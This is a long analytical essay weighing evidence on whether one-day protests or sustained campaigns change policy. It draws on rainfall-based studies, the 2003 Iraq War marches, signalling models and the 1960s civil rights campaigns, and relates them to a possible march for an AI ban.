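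Nobody has good evidence of how much the rain reduced participation, which is one reason to doubt the study's results. The best survey covered about 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 recalled joining a demonstration in 1970. Most versions of the analysis suggest that rain lowered participation slightly, but the simplest version finds no effect. The study therefore can't provide an estimate of the effect per participant, and its largest result holds only if a modest change in attendance altered the health of children born more than ten years later.

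Earth Day might still be the best example of a one-day event that helped change the law. Hungerman and Moorthy note that accounts of the period give it a role in the adoption of the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. The rainfall method can't test this, because those laws applied to wet and dry counties alike. Earth Day was also the idea of a sitting senator, Gaylord Nelson, so at least one legislator was already trying to force the environment onto the political agenda before the crowds gathered.

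### Why one day had lasting effects

Madestam and colleagues attribute much of the Tea Party's lasting effect to what people did after the rallies. They cite interviews by Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that people who met at rallies often founded local groups that met regularly, raised money and worked on elections. Counties without rain had about 13 percent more local organisers in 2010, and their residents gave about 15 percent more to one of the movement's political committees. Dry weather in 2009 also roughly doubled the size of the following year's rallies.

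A rival explanation is that politicians learned from the crowds how many conservative voters they had. Madestam and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. Politicians know when it has rained and can allow for its effect on crowd size. Even if they didn't, the difference between wet and dry districts should have shrunk as polls and other news arrived, but the effect on voting in Congress was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009. The estimates for the two years overlap, so this is only modest evidence. The survey results are more persuasive, because they suggest that people in dry districts had become more conservative.

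The Women's March followed a similar pattern. Larreboure and González estimate that for each additional 1 percent of a county's population that marched in 2017, about another 1.1 percent marched in 2018, although overall attendance fell by half. For Earth Day, Hungerman and Moorthy give the example of Walt Pomeroy, a student who led a river clean-up in Albion, Michigan. He later founded a confederation that came to represent over 100 student environmental groups, and he worked with officials on environmental policy. His story shows how a one-day event can recruit someone who stays involved for decades, although he might have had the same career without Earth Day.

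This makes it hard to use the studies to compare a single march with a sustained campaign. The Tea Party estimates combine the effect of a larger first day with the effect of about eighteen months of organising, so we can't tell from them what the same rallies would have achieved if no organising had followed. The studies offer some support for single marches, since not everyone who met at the rallies needed a plan for escalation before arriving. But by Madestam and colleagues' account, the day mattered largely because a campaign grew out of it.

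A march in Washington might be worse at producing that kind of growth. The Tea Party held more than 500 local rallies, where people could meet neighbours and arrange to see them again the next week. Marchers who travel to Washington are less likely to meet anyone from their own town, though organisers could help by putting pledgers in touch by area. Irreplaceable's national walkout is closer in form to the Tea Party's local rallies. The Tea Party also had a large party ready to turn its energy into votes, whereas neither major American party has adopted a ban on superintelligence as its cause.

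Repeating a large event may also bring diminishing returns. One Tea Party activist told Skocpol and Williamson that after a big rally in Washington in September 2009, more rallies like it seemed "anticlimactic". Fewer people attended the local rallies the following April, while the movement put more of its effort into organising and elections.

### Problems with using the weather

The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has catalogued many other ways weather can affect politics, any of which could violate the exclusion restriction. One is news coverage. Newspapers in rainy areas ran 20 to 25 percent fewer stories about the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, so some of the effect credited to attendance may have come from publicity. Larreboure and González found no link between temperature and the number of local articles about the Women's March. But they also calculated that the effects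 on turnout and on the combined vote for women and minority candidates could be zero if temperature had a direct effect about half as large as the total difference they measured.

Mellon's objection matters less for one day's rain than for a season's weather. A drought can ruin crops and change how farmers vote, but one damp afternoon in April 2009 is unlikely to have affected an election in November 2010 except through the rallies and the news about them. The objection also matters less for judging whether a successful day helps a movement than for estimating how many votes each marcher brings, though organisers usually want to know both.

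Spatial correlation is a more serious problem. Rain falls in large weather systems, so neighbouring counties tend to be wet or dry together, and they also tend to shift politically together. A study with 2,758 counties may therefore contain far fewer independent comparisons. If one large storm happened to cover a region already turning away from the Republicans, that shift could look like an effect of rain.

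Researchers can check for this by pretending the protest took place on another day. Madestam and colleagues reran their analysis with rain from 627 April days between 1980 and 2008, when no Tea Party existed. About 9 percent of those days produced an effect on the Republican vote share at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The ordinary calculation would put the chance of such a result at about 2.5 percent, so it overstated the strength of the evidence. When they combined all their outcomes, only 2.9 percent of the false dates produced a result as strong as the real one, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than the result for votes alone.

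Hungerman and Moorthy ran about 500 similar tests. Their findings on young people's attitudes and on birth defects both held up well; for attitudes, only 1 to 2.4 percent of false dates matched the result. Larreboure and González ran a more limited check, using temperatures on 21 January in the six preceding years. They also allowed for correlation between counties within 100 kilometres of each other, while the Tea Party study tried distances from about 550 to 2,200 kilometres. Unusual warmth in January often extends much further than 100 kilometres. Larreboure and González also grouped their errors by state, but their result is still the least secure of the three.

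The method can also fail. Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to study the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and found that protest helped the Democrats. But they also found statistically significant effects in six of nine placebo periods, which should have shown no effect, including one about a month before the protests began. Omar Wasow's rainfall study covers violent protests in the 1960s, so there are very few weather studies of peaceful ones.

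With so few studies, selective publication could bias the evidence. Researchers have little to publish if they find that rain did not affect attendance, or that attendance did not affect votes. Larreboure and González first found that rain did not affect attendance, and they had a paper to write only because another measure of the weather did. Researchers also choose famous protests, partly because good data exist for them.

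### Two reviews of the evidence

Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, published a favourable literature review by James Özden and Sam Glover in 2022. They had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects and can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe. They had medium confidence that movements can shift votes by 2 to 5 percent and public opinion by up to 10 percent. They had low confidence about effects on policy, on policymakers' beliefs and on public opinion over the long term.

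Özden and Glover chose unusually influential movements to learn what protests can achieve rather than what most do achieve, so their conclusions are a poor guide to the chances of a new march. They rated each claim by the number of sound studies that supported it, counting seven or more as strong. One critic pointed out that, with enough studies, even a useless method would produce seven favourable results by chance. Özden replied that they had also searched for contrary findings and should have described the measure as a share of all the studies they found. That answers part of the objection, but the share would still leave out unpublished studies with unfavourable results.

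A donor to PauseAI US, who disclosed wanting to find that protests work, later wrote a critical review. The reviewer accepted only natural experiments, rejected the Black Lives Matter result because of its failed tests, and criticised Özden and Glover for treating some correlations as causes. The reviewer still largely agreed with their ratings and gave a 90 percent probability that protests work in certain contexts, but doubted how far the findings extend to small, local or more radical protests.

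The reviewer also combined the Tea Party and Women's March studies. On average, an additional 1 percent of the population protesting was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points in vote share. To test for selective publication, the reviewer added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The average fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The original average is also hard to interpret, because it combines votes for one party with votes for women of both parties. Using the Democratic share for the Women's March would have given a much lower average, because that share did not change after the march.

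Neither review offers much support for the claim that protests change laws. The critical reviewer left out policy effects on the grounds that none of the natural experiments had tested them, but this overlooks the Tea Party study's results for Congress. That study found about one additional conservative vote per House member in 2010, which is the closest this research comes to measuring an effect on legislation.

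## The Iraq War protest of 15 February 2003 and how politicians read a demonstration

On 15 February 2003, millions of people in about 600 cities marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. It was probably the largest one-day protest up to that time. The United States and Britain invaded less than five weeks later. The best evidence of the protest's effect is what national leaders and their parliaments did next.

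### The crowds and their demand

Estimates of how many people marched vary widely. RFE/RL (2003), an American-funded broadcaster, put the worldwide total at 4 to 6 million, Deutsche Welle's *Global Protests Largest in Decades* (2003) at 6 to 11 million, and Dawn's *Up to 30m people demonstrated* (2003) at up to 30 million. In London, the police counted about 750,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antiwar Rallies Draw Millions Around World*, while the organisers claimed 1.5 million and London Museum's *Stop the War 2003* gives an upper estimate of 2 million. In Rome, the organisers' figure was five times that of the police.

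| Place | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Share of national population |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 750,000 | 2 million | 1.3% to 3.4% |
| Rome | 600,000 | 3 million | 1.1% to 5.3% |
| Cities across Spain | 1 million | 2 million or more | 2.4% to 4.8% |

If the higher turnout estimates are right, more than 3.5 percent of the population protested in both Italy and Spain, yet neither government stopped supporting the war. This suggests that Chenoweth's rule may not apply to policy demands.

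The marchers wanted their governments not to attack Iraq, and many wanted United Nations inspectors to have more time to look for weapons. Each government could meet the first demand on its own by staying out of the war, whereas a treaty on AI needs other governments to agree.

The march was also part of a series, though it is often remembered as a one-off. About 400,000 people had marched in London the previous September, and activists from across Europe had agreed on the February date at a meeting in Florence in November. The French political scientist Dominique Reynié estimated that 36 million people joined almost 3,000 protests between early January and mid-April 2003. The failure to stop the war is therefore evidence against the effectiveness of a series of marches as well as of a single one.

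### What the governments decided

The American government had little reason to give way to the protesters. Congress had authorised the war in October 2002, and the largest crowds were in Europe, whose citizens could not vote in American elections. President Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said the protests had not lessened the government's resolve, and there is no good reason to doubt her.

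The march had a better chance in Britain, where Tony Blair's Labour Party was divided and many of the marchers had voted for him. Blair spoke at a party conference in Glasgow that day and did not change his position. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the war, later found that he believed standing "shoulder to shoulder" with the United States was an essential act of solidarity with Britain's main ally and served the country's long-term interests. The march gave him no new information about the value of that alliance. His government responded to the public's doubts by arguing its case harder, through what the Inquiry calls a "pro-active communications strategy".

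The Labour revolt over Iraq grew after the march. Two earlier revolts had involved 41 and 32 Labour MPs, according to The Independent's *Revolt of the backbenchers*. On 26 February, eleven days after the march, 120 Labour MPs voted against the government, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2003). On 18 March the number rose to 139, as BBC News' *Blair wins war backing amid revolt* (2003) reported. They supported an amendment stating that the case for war was not yet established. It failed by 217 votes to 396, and the Commons then approved the war by 412 to 149.

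The march probably accounts for part of the jump in February. Lynne Jones, a Labour MP who opposed the war, wrote the day after that vote that public opinion was affecting MPs' votes as much as the party whips normally do. But she was writing about public opinion in general, and polls had shown for months that most Britons opposed the war. MPs were also organising before the march. *Iraq War* (2003), a motion that set strict conditions for British involvement, dates from 11 February and eventually gathered 139 signatures from several parties (by coincidence, the same number as the Labour rebels in March). Some of the later rebels had been waiting to see whether the Security Council would authorise force, and it never did. Separating the march's effect from these other causes would require comparing MPs who had many constituents at the march with otherwise similar MPs who had few.

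Even if the march had caused the whole increase since the earlier revolts, another 90 MPs would have had to change sides for the amendment to pass. The breakdown by party in TheyWorkForYou's *Iraq — Case for war not established — rejected* (2003) suggests that it would have been easier to win through the Conservatives, the main opposition party. They supported the war, and 139 of their MPs voted with the government. If those MPs had voted the other way, the amendment would have passed by 356 to 257. A Conservative leader who opposed the war would have mattered more than another million marchers. The United States could still have invaded without Britain.

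The protesters' cause did best in Turkey. On 1 March its parliament failed to approve the deployment of American troops, who had hoped to open a northern front from Turkish territory. More members voted for the deployment than against it, but abstentions left it just short of the majority it needed. The invasion still went ahead from the south. The Turkish crowds on 15 February were small. The authorities had banned the Istanbul rally, and the few thousand people who came pretended to be attending a press conference. Tens of thousands rallied in Ankara on the day of the vote, and they may have mattered because the vote was so close. But about 94 percent of Turks opposed an attack on Iraq, according to polls cited by RFE/RL, and the war would have been on their own border, so members of parliament hardly needed a march to know what voters thought.

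If the protest affected policy in Spain, it did so through an election. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, the leader of the opposition Socialists, publicly sided with the marchers against the government. His party won the election of March 2004, and he withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. But three days before the vote, bombs on Madrid commuter trains had killed about 190 people, and the government had wrongly blamed Basque separatists, so it is hard to credit much of the result to a march thirteen months earlier. In Britain, neither of the two largest parties sided with the marchers, and Labour won again in 2005 with a smaller majority.

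### What became of the movement

The protests shrank once the war began. At least 350,000 people around the world demonstrated on 20 March, and in several American cities they blocked traffic. This was the first serious attempt to make things difficult for the authorities, and it came after the decision to go to war. Between 150,000 and 300,000 people marched in Washington in September 2005. By the fifth anniversary of the invasion, in 2008, American organisers had mostly replaced mass marches with smaller acts of civil disobedience. The last American troops left at the end of 2011.

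People who took part still disagree about whether the march achieved anything. The writer Tariq Ali, who spoke at the London rally, said ten years later that it had left no lasting legacy, while the peace activist Milan Rai thought it had achieved far more than people realised. The best candidate for a lasting effect is Parliament's role in decisions about war. A British prime minister can legally send troops to fight without a vote, but MPs demanded one in a motion of 12 February, *Parliament And Iraq* (2003). They got it in March, which set a precedent, and in August 2013 the Commons refused to support air strikes on Syria. But the motion came before the march, and by 2013 MPs had a stronger reason for caution, because they had seen how the Iraq War turned out.

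### How much a crowd tells a politician

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) helps explain why a huge march can fail to change a decision. In the model, each citizen knows something about how a policy affects them, and a political leader tries to learn from how many protest. Protesting takes time and effort, and most people would rather let others do it.

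The leader can't take the crowd at face value, because some of the people in it would have come regardless. Lohmann calls them extremists, meaning only that their preferences are so strong that they protest whatever they know about the policy. At the other end are people who barely mind which policy wins, and they stay at home. The only informative protesters are moderates who have learned something that worries them enough to act. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout:

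*estimated moderates = turnout − extremists expected to come anyway*

The policy changes if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a prime minister will drop a policy if more than 100,000 moderates march against it. One protest draws 250,000 people, but 200,000 extremists were expected to turn out for its cause. That leaves 50,000 moderates, so the prime minister keeps the policy. Another protest draws 150,000 people for a cause with only 20,000 known extremists. That leaves 130,000 moderates, so the prime minister drops the policy even though the crowd is smaller.

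A leader therefore learns from a crowd only to the extent that it is larger, more varied or harder to join than the leader expected. A larger crowd than expected includes more moderates, a varied one is less likely to consist entirely of people who would have come anyway, and a protest that is hard to join keeps away people who care only a little.

The London march did well on size and variety. The BBC had predicted about 500,000 people, and even the police count was about 50% higher. Families with children and first-time protesters walked alongside veteran activists, and the Los Angeles Times found many Labour members among them. But the march required little sacrifice from most marchers, who gave up one Saturday to do something legal and safe. Still, it is hard to believe that the march failed because Blair did not notice how many moderates were in it.

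The threshold is a better explanation. A leader who expects a change of policy to damage the country's main alliance needs a much stronger signal to make that change. In the example, if the threshold rose from 100,000 to 2 million, neither crowd would change the leader's decision. Blair also believed intelligence reports about Iraqi weapons, which the marchers had not seen and which turned out to be wrong. A leader who thinks the crowd is missing the crucial facts will learn little from its size.

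Officials who deal with AI are in a somewhat different position, because AI companies hold many of the crucial facts. A few hundred engineers protesting against their own employers might therefore tell a minister more than many thousands of other people would, especially if the engineers risked their jobs by protesting. But officials could still be as hard to persuade as Blair was. A president who believes that limits on AI would hand military superiority to China will not accept them merely because a crowd was larger than expected.

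### Testing demonstrations on politicians

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) used invented news items to test how politicians respond to different features of a protest. The 269 national and regional politicians in Belgium who took part were 65 percent of those approached, and included 12 ministers and six party leaders. Each watched two television news items, each about a minute long, on a demonstration in Brussels for a fairer and faster asylum procedure. The researchers varied the protest but kept the demand the same.

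The features came from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who had argued that protesters impress those in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In the worthy version the marchers stayed calm, and in the other they broke shop windows and police arrested some of them. United marchers had a single message, while divided ones also demanded peace in Syria. The crowd was either more than 5,000 and larger than expected, or about 500 and smaller than expected. Committed protesters had marched ten days earlier and planned to march again the following week, while uncommitted ones had no further plans.

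After each item, the politicians answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. Wouters and Walgrave combined the answers into three measures: how much the issue mattered to the politicians, how far they agreed with the protesters, and whether they would consider acting, for example by making a public statement or asking a question in parliament.

| Feature of the protest | Importance of the issue | Agreement | Intention to act |
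|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Unity | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Worthiness | *+0.03* | +0.38 | *+0.12* |
| Commitment | *+0.18* | *+0.11* | *+0.16* |

The estimates in italics are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The number of protesters and their unity affected all three measures, while calm behaviour made politicians more sympathetic but not more likely to act. A protest that did well on every feature scored about 5.3 on intention to act, compared with 4.2 for one that did badly on all of them.

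The weak result for commitment gives only limited support to the case for a single march. Mentioning "another protest next week" added little, but the estimate for intention to act is compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to one nearly as large as the estimate for numbers. The two versions differed in more than commitment, since the uncommitted protesters appeared on screen smoking and drinking with their hands in their pockets. A sentence in a news item is also a poor substitute for a real campaign, in which the same politician might hear from the same people every month for years. Wouters and Walgrave note in their own review that studies of how often protests occur have had mixed results.

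The result for crowd size fits Lohmann's model, but the experiment can't show whether politicians respond to size or to surprise, because the large crowd was always larger than expected and the small one always smaller.

What politicians already believed mattered far more than anything the protesters did. The model's most sympathetic type of politician scored 9.5 on intention to act, and its most hostile type scored 2.2. Left-wing and right-wing politicians responded similarly to a protest's features but from very different starting points. A one-point gain might tip a politician in the middle but would make no practical difference to a firm opponent. Wouters and Walgrave suspect that protests could have larger effects on newer issues, where politicians have not yet settled their views. AI would be a good candidate, at least until the parties take sides.

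Size mattered less in a later Belgian experiment. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner 2024) compares how 1,003 local politicians responded to protests that differed in peacefulness, size and how easily politicians could act on the demand. Peaceful protests produced the most responsive reactions, while the effect of large ones was mostly limited to the agenda of the politician's own party. Local politicians deal with different matters from ministers, so the findings of both experiments may be right.

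### From opinions to votes

The politicians gave all these answers while looking at a screen, with nothing at stake. They did not have to defy a party whip, upset an ally or find money in a budget. In March 2003, 245 Labour MPs voted with Blair on the amendment, and a good number of them probably had doubts about the war. An experiment that measured sympathy with the marchers would not have measured the pressures that kept those MPs voting with him.

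*Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause, 2020) compared protests over civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties, as reported in *The New York Times*, with votes in the US Congress from 1991 to 1996. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of non-protesters, and they gave the most support to low-income, minority and grassroots groups. Gause argues that people with little money or spare time protest only when an issue matters a great deal to them, so their protests are stronger evidence of how they will vote in elections.

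This evidence is closer to policy than a survey is, but it can't use chance differences in the weather to separate cause from effect, as was possible for the Tea Party's influence on votes in Congress. People may protest more where their representative is already sympathetic. If Gause is right, though, a march of well-paid professionals who can easily afford a flight to Washington is a fairly weak signal, and organisers might do better to bring people for whom the trip is a sacrifice. Even then, Gause warns in UC San Diego Today's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest* that there is often a gap between a legislator's wish to address an issue and any meaningful improvement.

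Protest can also get an issue onto the agenda without deciding what happens to it. *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, by Walgrave and Vliegenthart, followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention an issue got in parliament, government and legislation, though the effects differed among the three. More attention does not necessarily help the protesters, as the Vietnam War suggests.

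Americans protested against the Vietnam War for about eight years, which makes it a better test of persistence than Iraq. At least some of the crowds were also surprising. A journalist quoted by Steele (2017) described one march in Washington as "twice as large as anyone expected". In *The War at Home* (2002), McAdam and Su compared protests reported in *The New York Times* with votes on the war in Congress between 1965 and 1973. They looked separately at how often Congress voted on the war and at whether the votes favoured peace.

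Large demonstrations were associated with more votes on the war but a lower chance that a vote would favour peace. The most extreme protests, which involved violence or damage to property, were associated with fewer votes but a higher chance that each would favour peace. Neither Lohmann's model nor the theory that disruption forces concessions predicts both patterns. Wouters and Walgrave cite the study as evidence that large demonstrations work, but mention only the higher number of votes.

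A lower success rate can still mean more successes. If Congress held 10 votes and the peace side won 4, and large marches raised the total to 15 votes with 5 wins, the success rate would fall from 40 to 33 percent while the number of wins rose. Whether that helps the movement depends on whether it needs one decisive win or has to avoid repeated public defeats. The study also covers only one country and one war. Casualties, the draft and public opinion all changed along with the protests during that war, so the associations may not reflect the effects of protest at all.

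Congress eventually barred further American military operations in Indochina in 1973, but the president had already withdrawn the troops. For AI campaigners, the most useful warning from the study is that a large march that prompts an early vote on a ban might lead to a heavy defeat, and legislators who have voted against a ban once may find it harder to support one later.

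## The civil rights campaigns of 1960 to 1965 and the March on Washington

President Kennedy sent his civil rights bill to Congress ten weeks before the March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom, so the march can't have caused him to propose it. About 250,000 people who wanted the bill passed joined the march on 28 August 1963. People usually cite it as the model of a single decisive protest because Martin Luther King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech there and the Civil Rights Act followed ten months later.

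| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 1960 | Black students begin sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina |
| 3 April to 10 May 1963 | Campaign in Birmingham, Alabama |
| 11 June 1963 | Kennedy calls for a civil rights law on television |
| 19 June 1963 | Kennedy sends his bill to Congress |
| 28 August 1963 | March on Washington |
| 22 November 1963 | An assassin kills Kennedy, and Lyndon Johnson becomes president |
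| 2 July 1964 | Johnson signs the Civil Rights Act |
| 7 March 1965 | Police attack marchers in Selma, Alabama |
| 6 August 1965 | Johnson signs the Voting Rights Act |

### The sit-ins of 1960

Department stores across the South sold goods to black customers but would not let them sit down to eat. In Greensboro, four students took seats at a whites-only lunch counter and asked for service. By mid-April, students had started sit-ins in more than 60 cities, usually with pickets or a boycott as well. The stores lost business while this lasted, and they could end the protests by serving everyone at their lunch counters.

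*Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) compares 334 Southern cities, 66 of which had sit-ins before mid-April 1960. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had lunch counters open to black customers. After adjusting for the strength of local civil rights groups, black incomes, white support for segregation and other differences, the paper estimates that a sit-in made the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 about five times as high. The interval calculated from the paper's standard error is wide, from about 1.5 to 16 times. At five times the odds, a city with a 10 percent chance of desegregating without a sit-in would have about a 36 percent chance with one.

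Students may have picked cities where merchants were more willing to give way, and sit-ins were more common where fewer voters backed strict segregationists. Biggs and Andrews adjusted for this, and the effect was nearly as large when they compared cities only with others in the same state. This is weaker evidence than a natural experiment but much stronger than a list of famous victories, because it includes the cities where nothing happened.

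Many merchants resisted desegregation because they feared losing white customers to rivals that stayed segregated. In Austin, the managers of two national chains would desegregate only if locally owned stores joined them. Usually a committee solved this problem by arranging for stores to desegregate together, as in Nashville, where six stores opened their counters at the same time. A city was also more likely to desegregate if others nearby had already done so, even if it had no sit-ins of its own. This effect had faded by the summer of 1961.

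Different groups seem to have had different strengths. Sit-ins were more likely where the Congress of Racial Equality, an activist group, had a chapter. The number of ordinary members in the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a much larger organisation, predicted desegregation but not sit-ins. Its older leaders often already knew the white officials and businessmen they had to negotiate with.

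### Birmingham, April and May 1963

The Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth had led a local campaign against segregation in Birmingham since 1956. In 1963 he brought in King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which had recently failed to end segregation in Albany, Georgia. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *African Americans campaign for equal accommodations, Birmingham, Alabama, USA, 1963* lists six demands. The organisers wanted downtown stores to desegregate and hire black staff fairly. They also wanted the authorities to drop charges against protesters, and the city to hire fairly, reopen its parks and set up a biracial committee to plan school desegregation.

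The Birmingham campaign first targeted merchants, who could desegregate their own stores and press the city commission to repeal the segregation laws. According to BlackPast's *The Birmingham Campaign (1963)*, the campaign focused its pressure on the Easter season, the second-biggest shopping season of the year.

The Birmingham campaign began with sit-ins on 3 April 1963 and went badly. Usually fewer than 30 people were willing to risk arrest, and many established black leaders opposed the protests. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police, at first had his officers arrest protesters politely, which gave reporters little to write about. Journalists paid more attention after the police used dogs on a crowd of black bystanders, so the organisers turned to marches on city hall. King defied a court order against marching and went to jail on 12 April, but Encyclopedia of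 Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963* notes that this did little to increase support.

On 2 May, the organisers sent hundreds of schoolchildren out to march. The police arrested so many that the jails filled, and the next day Connor turned fire hoses on the marchers. Photographs appeared on front pages across the country, and Kennedy sent Burke Marshall, the Justice Department's head of civil rights, to arrange negotiations.

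In the settlement of 10 May, the merchants agreed to desegregate lunch counters, rest rooms, fitting rooms and drinking fountains within 90 days, and to hire black sales staff within 60. The two sides would also set up a biracial committee. The merchants could grant most of these terms on their own. The terms did not include reopening the parks, fair hiring by the city or a timetable for the schools, so the database's score of five out of six for achieving the demands seems generous. Klansmen responded with bombings, and riots followed, according to the Civil Rights Digital Library's *Birmingham Demonstrations*. The city did not fully desegregate until after the Civil Rights Act.

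Scholars disagree about whether the organisers meant to provoke police violence. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) says that civil rights leaders chose Birmingham because they expected its police chief to lose his temper and shock white moderates. Encyclopedia of Alabama denies that they planned to use police violence to make Kennedy act, since mass arrests had failed in Albany and his administration had offered the movement no support. Whatever they intended, it took them a month to find a tactic that worked, and a one-day march would not have given them time to look for one.

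### From local protests to a federal bill

In February 1963, Kennedy told Congress that racial equality was a moral matter but proposed only modest measures. Four months later he asked for a law giving all Americans the right to service in hotels, restaurants, theatres and shops. Many historians credit the Birmingham campaign with the change. Andrews and Gaby's *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (2015) uses government records to argue that the number and persistence of protests elsewhere also mattered. By one estimate there were 758 demonstrations in ten weeks that spring, with over 13,000 arrests. The administration had been sending officials to calm one city at a time and could not keep up with the number of protests.

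In a memo for a 4 June meeting with hotel, restaurant and theatre owners, an assistant attorney general in the Kennedy administration called further protest inevitable and the protesters' demands legitimate. The Justice Department also urged businesses to desegregate voluntarily. At the end of the year it reported progress in 69 percent of Southern cities and cited the lack of progress in the other 31 percent as proof that the country needed a law.

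The memos are unusually good evidence about elite opinion because officials wrote them at the time. But they can't show what Kennedy would have done without the protests, and some of his advisers already thought he needed a civil rights initiative to win re-election in 1964. Andrews and Gaby claim that public opinion changed little in the first half of 1963, but Wasow's polling data contradict this. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. The protests probably caused much of that rise, so they may have influenced Kennedy through voters as well as through his officials.

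### What the march added

King believed that a civil rights bill had no chance without impressive public action, according to the White House Historical Association. The trade union leader A. Philip Randolph was already planning an October march for jobs, and the two plans became one march in August. Some members of Congress feared violence. The National Archives' *We Shall Overcome* (2013) describes a Southern congressman's resolution calling for an end to all mass protests while Congress considered the bill.

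Most accounts say the march influenced the public rather than Congress. Macmillan's *Legislating Civil Rights, 1963–1965*, part of a history textbook, concludes that it galvanised public opinion but changed few votes in Congress. The Week's *4 big accomplishments of the 1963 March on Washington* cites historians who think it built support, especially among white Americans. Karabell (2003), in *The Turning Point for a Reluctant White House*, goes further, arguing that the march helped push a hesitant Kennedy to embrace reform. The march may have made Kennedy fight harder for his civil rights bill, but he had already publicly committed to it.

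The polls also suggest that the march played a limited role. The share of people who named civil rights as an important problem had already reached 48 percent by the middle of the year, before the march, and it soon fell almost as fast as it had risen. The march could still have made white Americans more sympathetic to the movement, which these polls didn't measure. Seeing a quarter of a million people march peacefully may also have reassured those who expected a riot.

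Southern senators kept blocking the civil rights bill after the march. In September, white supremacists bombed a Birmingham church and killed four girls. After Kennedy's death in November, Johnson, a Southerner who had once led the Senate's Democrats, made the bill a priority. The march may well have helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the bombing, Kennedy's death and Johnson's skill.

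The 1965 events in Selma resembled Birmingham more than the March on Washington. Wasow notes that organisers chose the town partly because it was near television stations in Montgomery. On 7 March, police attacked people marching for the right to vote. Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law eight days later and signed one within five months.

### Protest, news and votes, 1960 to 1972

Wasow looked for such effects across hundreds of black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. He combined protest records with 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, about 400,000 pages of the Congressional Record, opinion polls, and county results from three presidential elections.

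Wasow tested whether protests on one day helped predict the next day's headlines and speeches in Congress, after accounting for earlier headlines and speeches. Nonviolent protests predicted more talk of civil rights, and violent ones predicted more talk of riots. He also ran 18 checks for links that his theory said should not exist, such as nonviolent protests predicting talk of riots, and 17 found no link. These tests make it less likely that politicians were simply leading the protesters, but they can't rule out a common cause, such as a coming debate in Congress that prompted both protests and speeches.

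The tone of news coverage depended mainly on what the protesters did. Newspapers tended to use the language of rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, but wrote about riots when protesters were violent, even if the police had shown restraint. However, Inkstick's *The Power of Protest Part I* reports Wasow's finding that *The New York Times* gave almost three times as much coverage to protests with violence on both sides as to entirely peaceful ones.

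Wasow used the Democratic share of the presidential vote as a rough measure of support for black Americans' interests. He counted a county as close to a protest if one took place within 100 miles in the two years before an election.

| Counties close to | Estimated effect on the Democratic share |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent protests, 1964 to 1972 | +1.6 to +2.5 points |
| Violent protests, 1964 to 1972 | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
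| Violent protests in April 1968, without using rainfall | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Violent protests in April 1968, using rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

Wasow's April 1968 estimates cover 137 violent protests after King's assassination. He used rain that week as a natural experiment in counties that were at least 90 percent white. He also simulated the 1968 election without those protests, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of the simulations.

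The objections to the weather studies of the Tea Party and the Women's March apply here too. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, lists 194 ways the exclusion restriction might fail. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), estimated that the 2,758 counties in the Tea Party study were worth more like 5 or 10 independent observations. Wasow found that rain earlier and later that April did not predict the vote, but the Tea Party study ran a much larger check, using 627 alternative dates. Wasow's estimates that use rainfall are also at least three times as large as his estimates that don't, which can be a sign that something besides protest was involved.

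The election simulation is even less reliable. It treats the effect of violent protest as almost exactly 2 points, so the 75 percent figure reflects very little of the uncertainty about that effect. The scenario also assumes that King was not assassinated, which could have changed the election in many other ways.

The estimate for nonviolent protest matters most to people planning a peaceful march, but no rainfall test supports it. It relies on comparisons between similar counties and on changes within the same county over time. Activists may have protested in places that were already becoming more sympathetic.

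Other critics question how much Wasow's results mean. A writer in Current Affairs (2020) objected to framing the question as violent versus nonviolent protest, arguing that the questions researchers choose influence how people see the world. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics are very different today and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had found that a riot in Los Angeles moved some voters in a liberal direction on education measures. So protester violence may not always backfire, though Wasow's evidence that it did in the 1960s is fairly strong even without the rainfall estimates.

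### Lakey's case against one-off protests

In *Why protests are usually a waste of time*, George Lakey (2018) draws on his experience in the civil rights movement to argue that one-off protests waste effort while campaigns can win. He cannot remember any one-off protest he joined that changed the policy it targeted. He compares holding such a protest to a general fighting one battle and then sending the troops home. He thinks people in power ask whether a crowd comes from an organisation that will keep going or will simply disperse.

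Lakey argues that a campaign, unlike a single protest, has time to win allies and train people. In an earlier version of the argument, in Common Dreams (2016), he also says that campaigners get feedback and can improve, while the effect of a single protest is hard to measure. He thinks one-off marches also invite violence, because people who see no plan for escalation may try to escalate on the spot. If Wasow is right, that violence could lose a movement votes.

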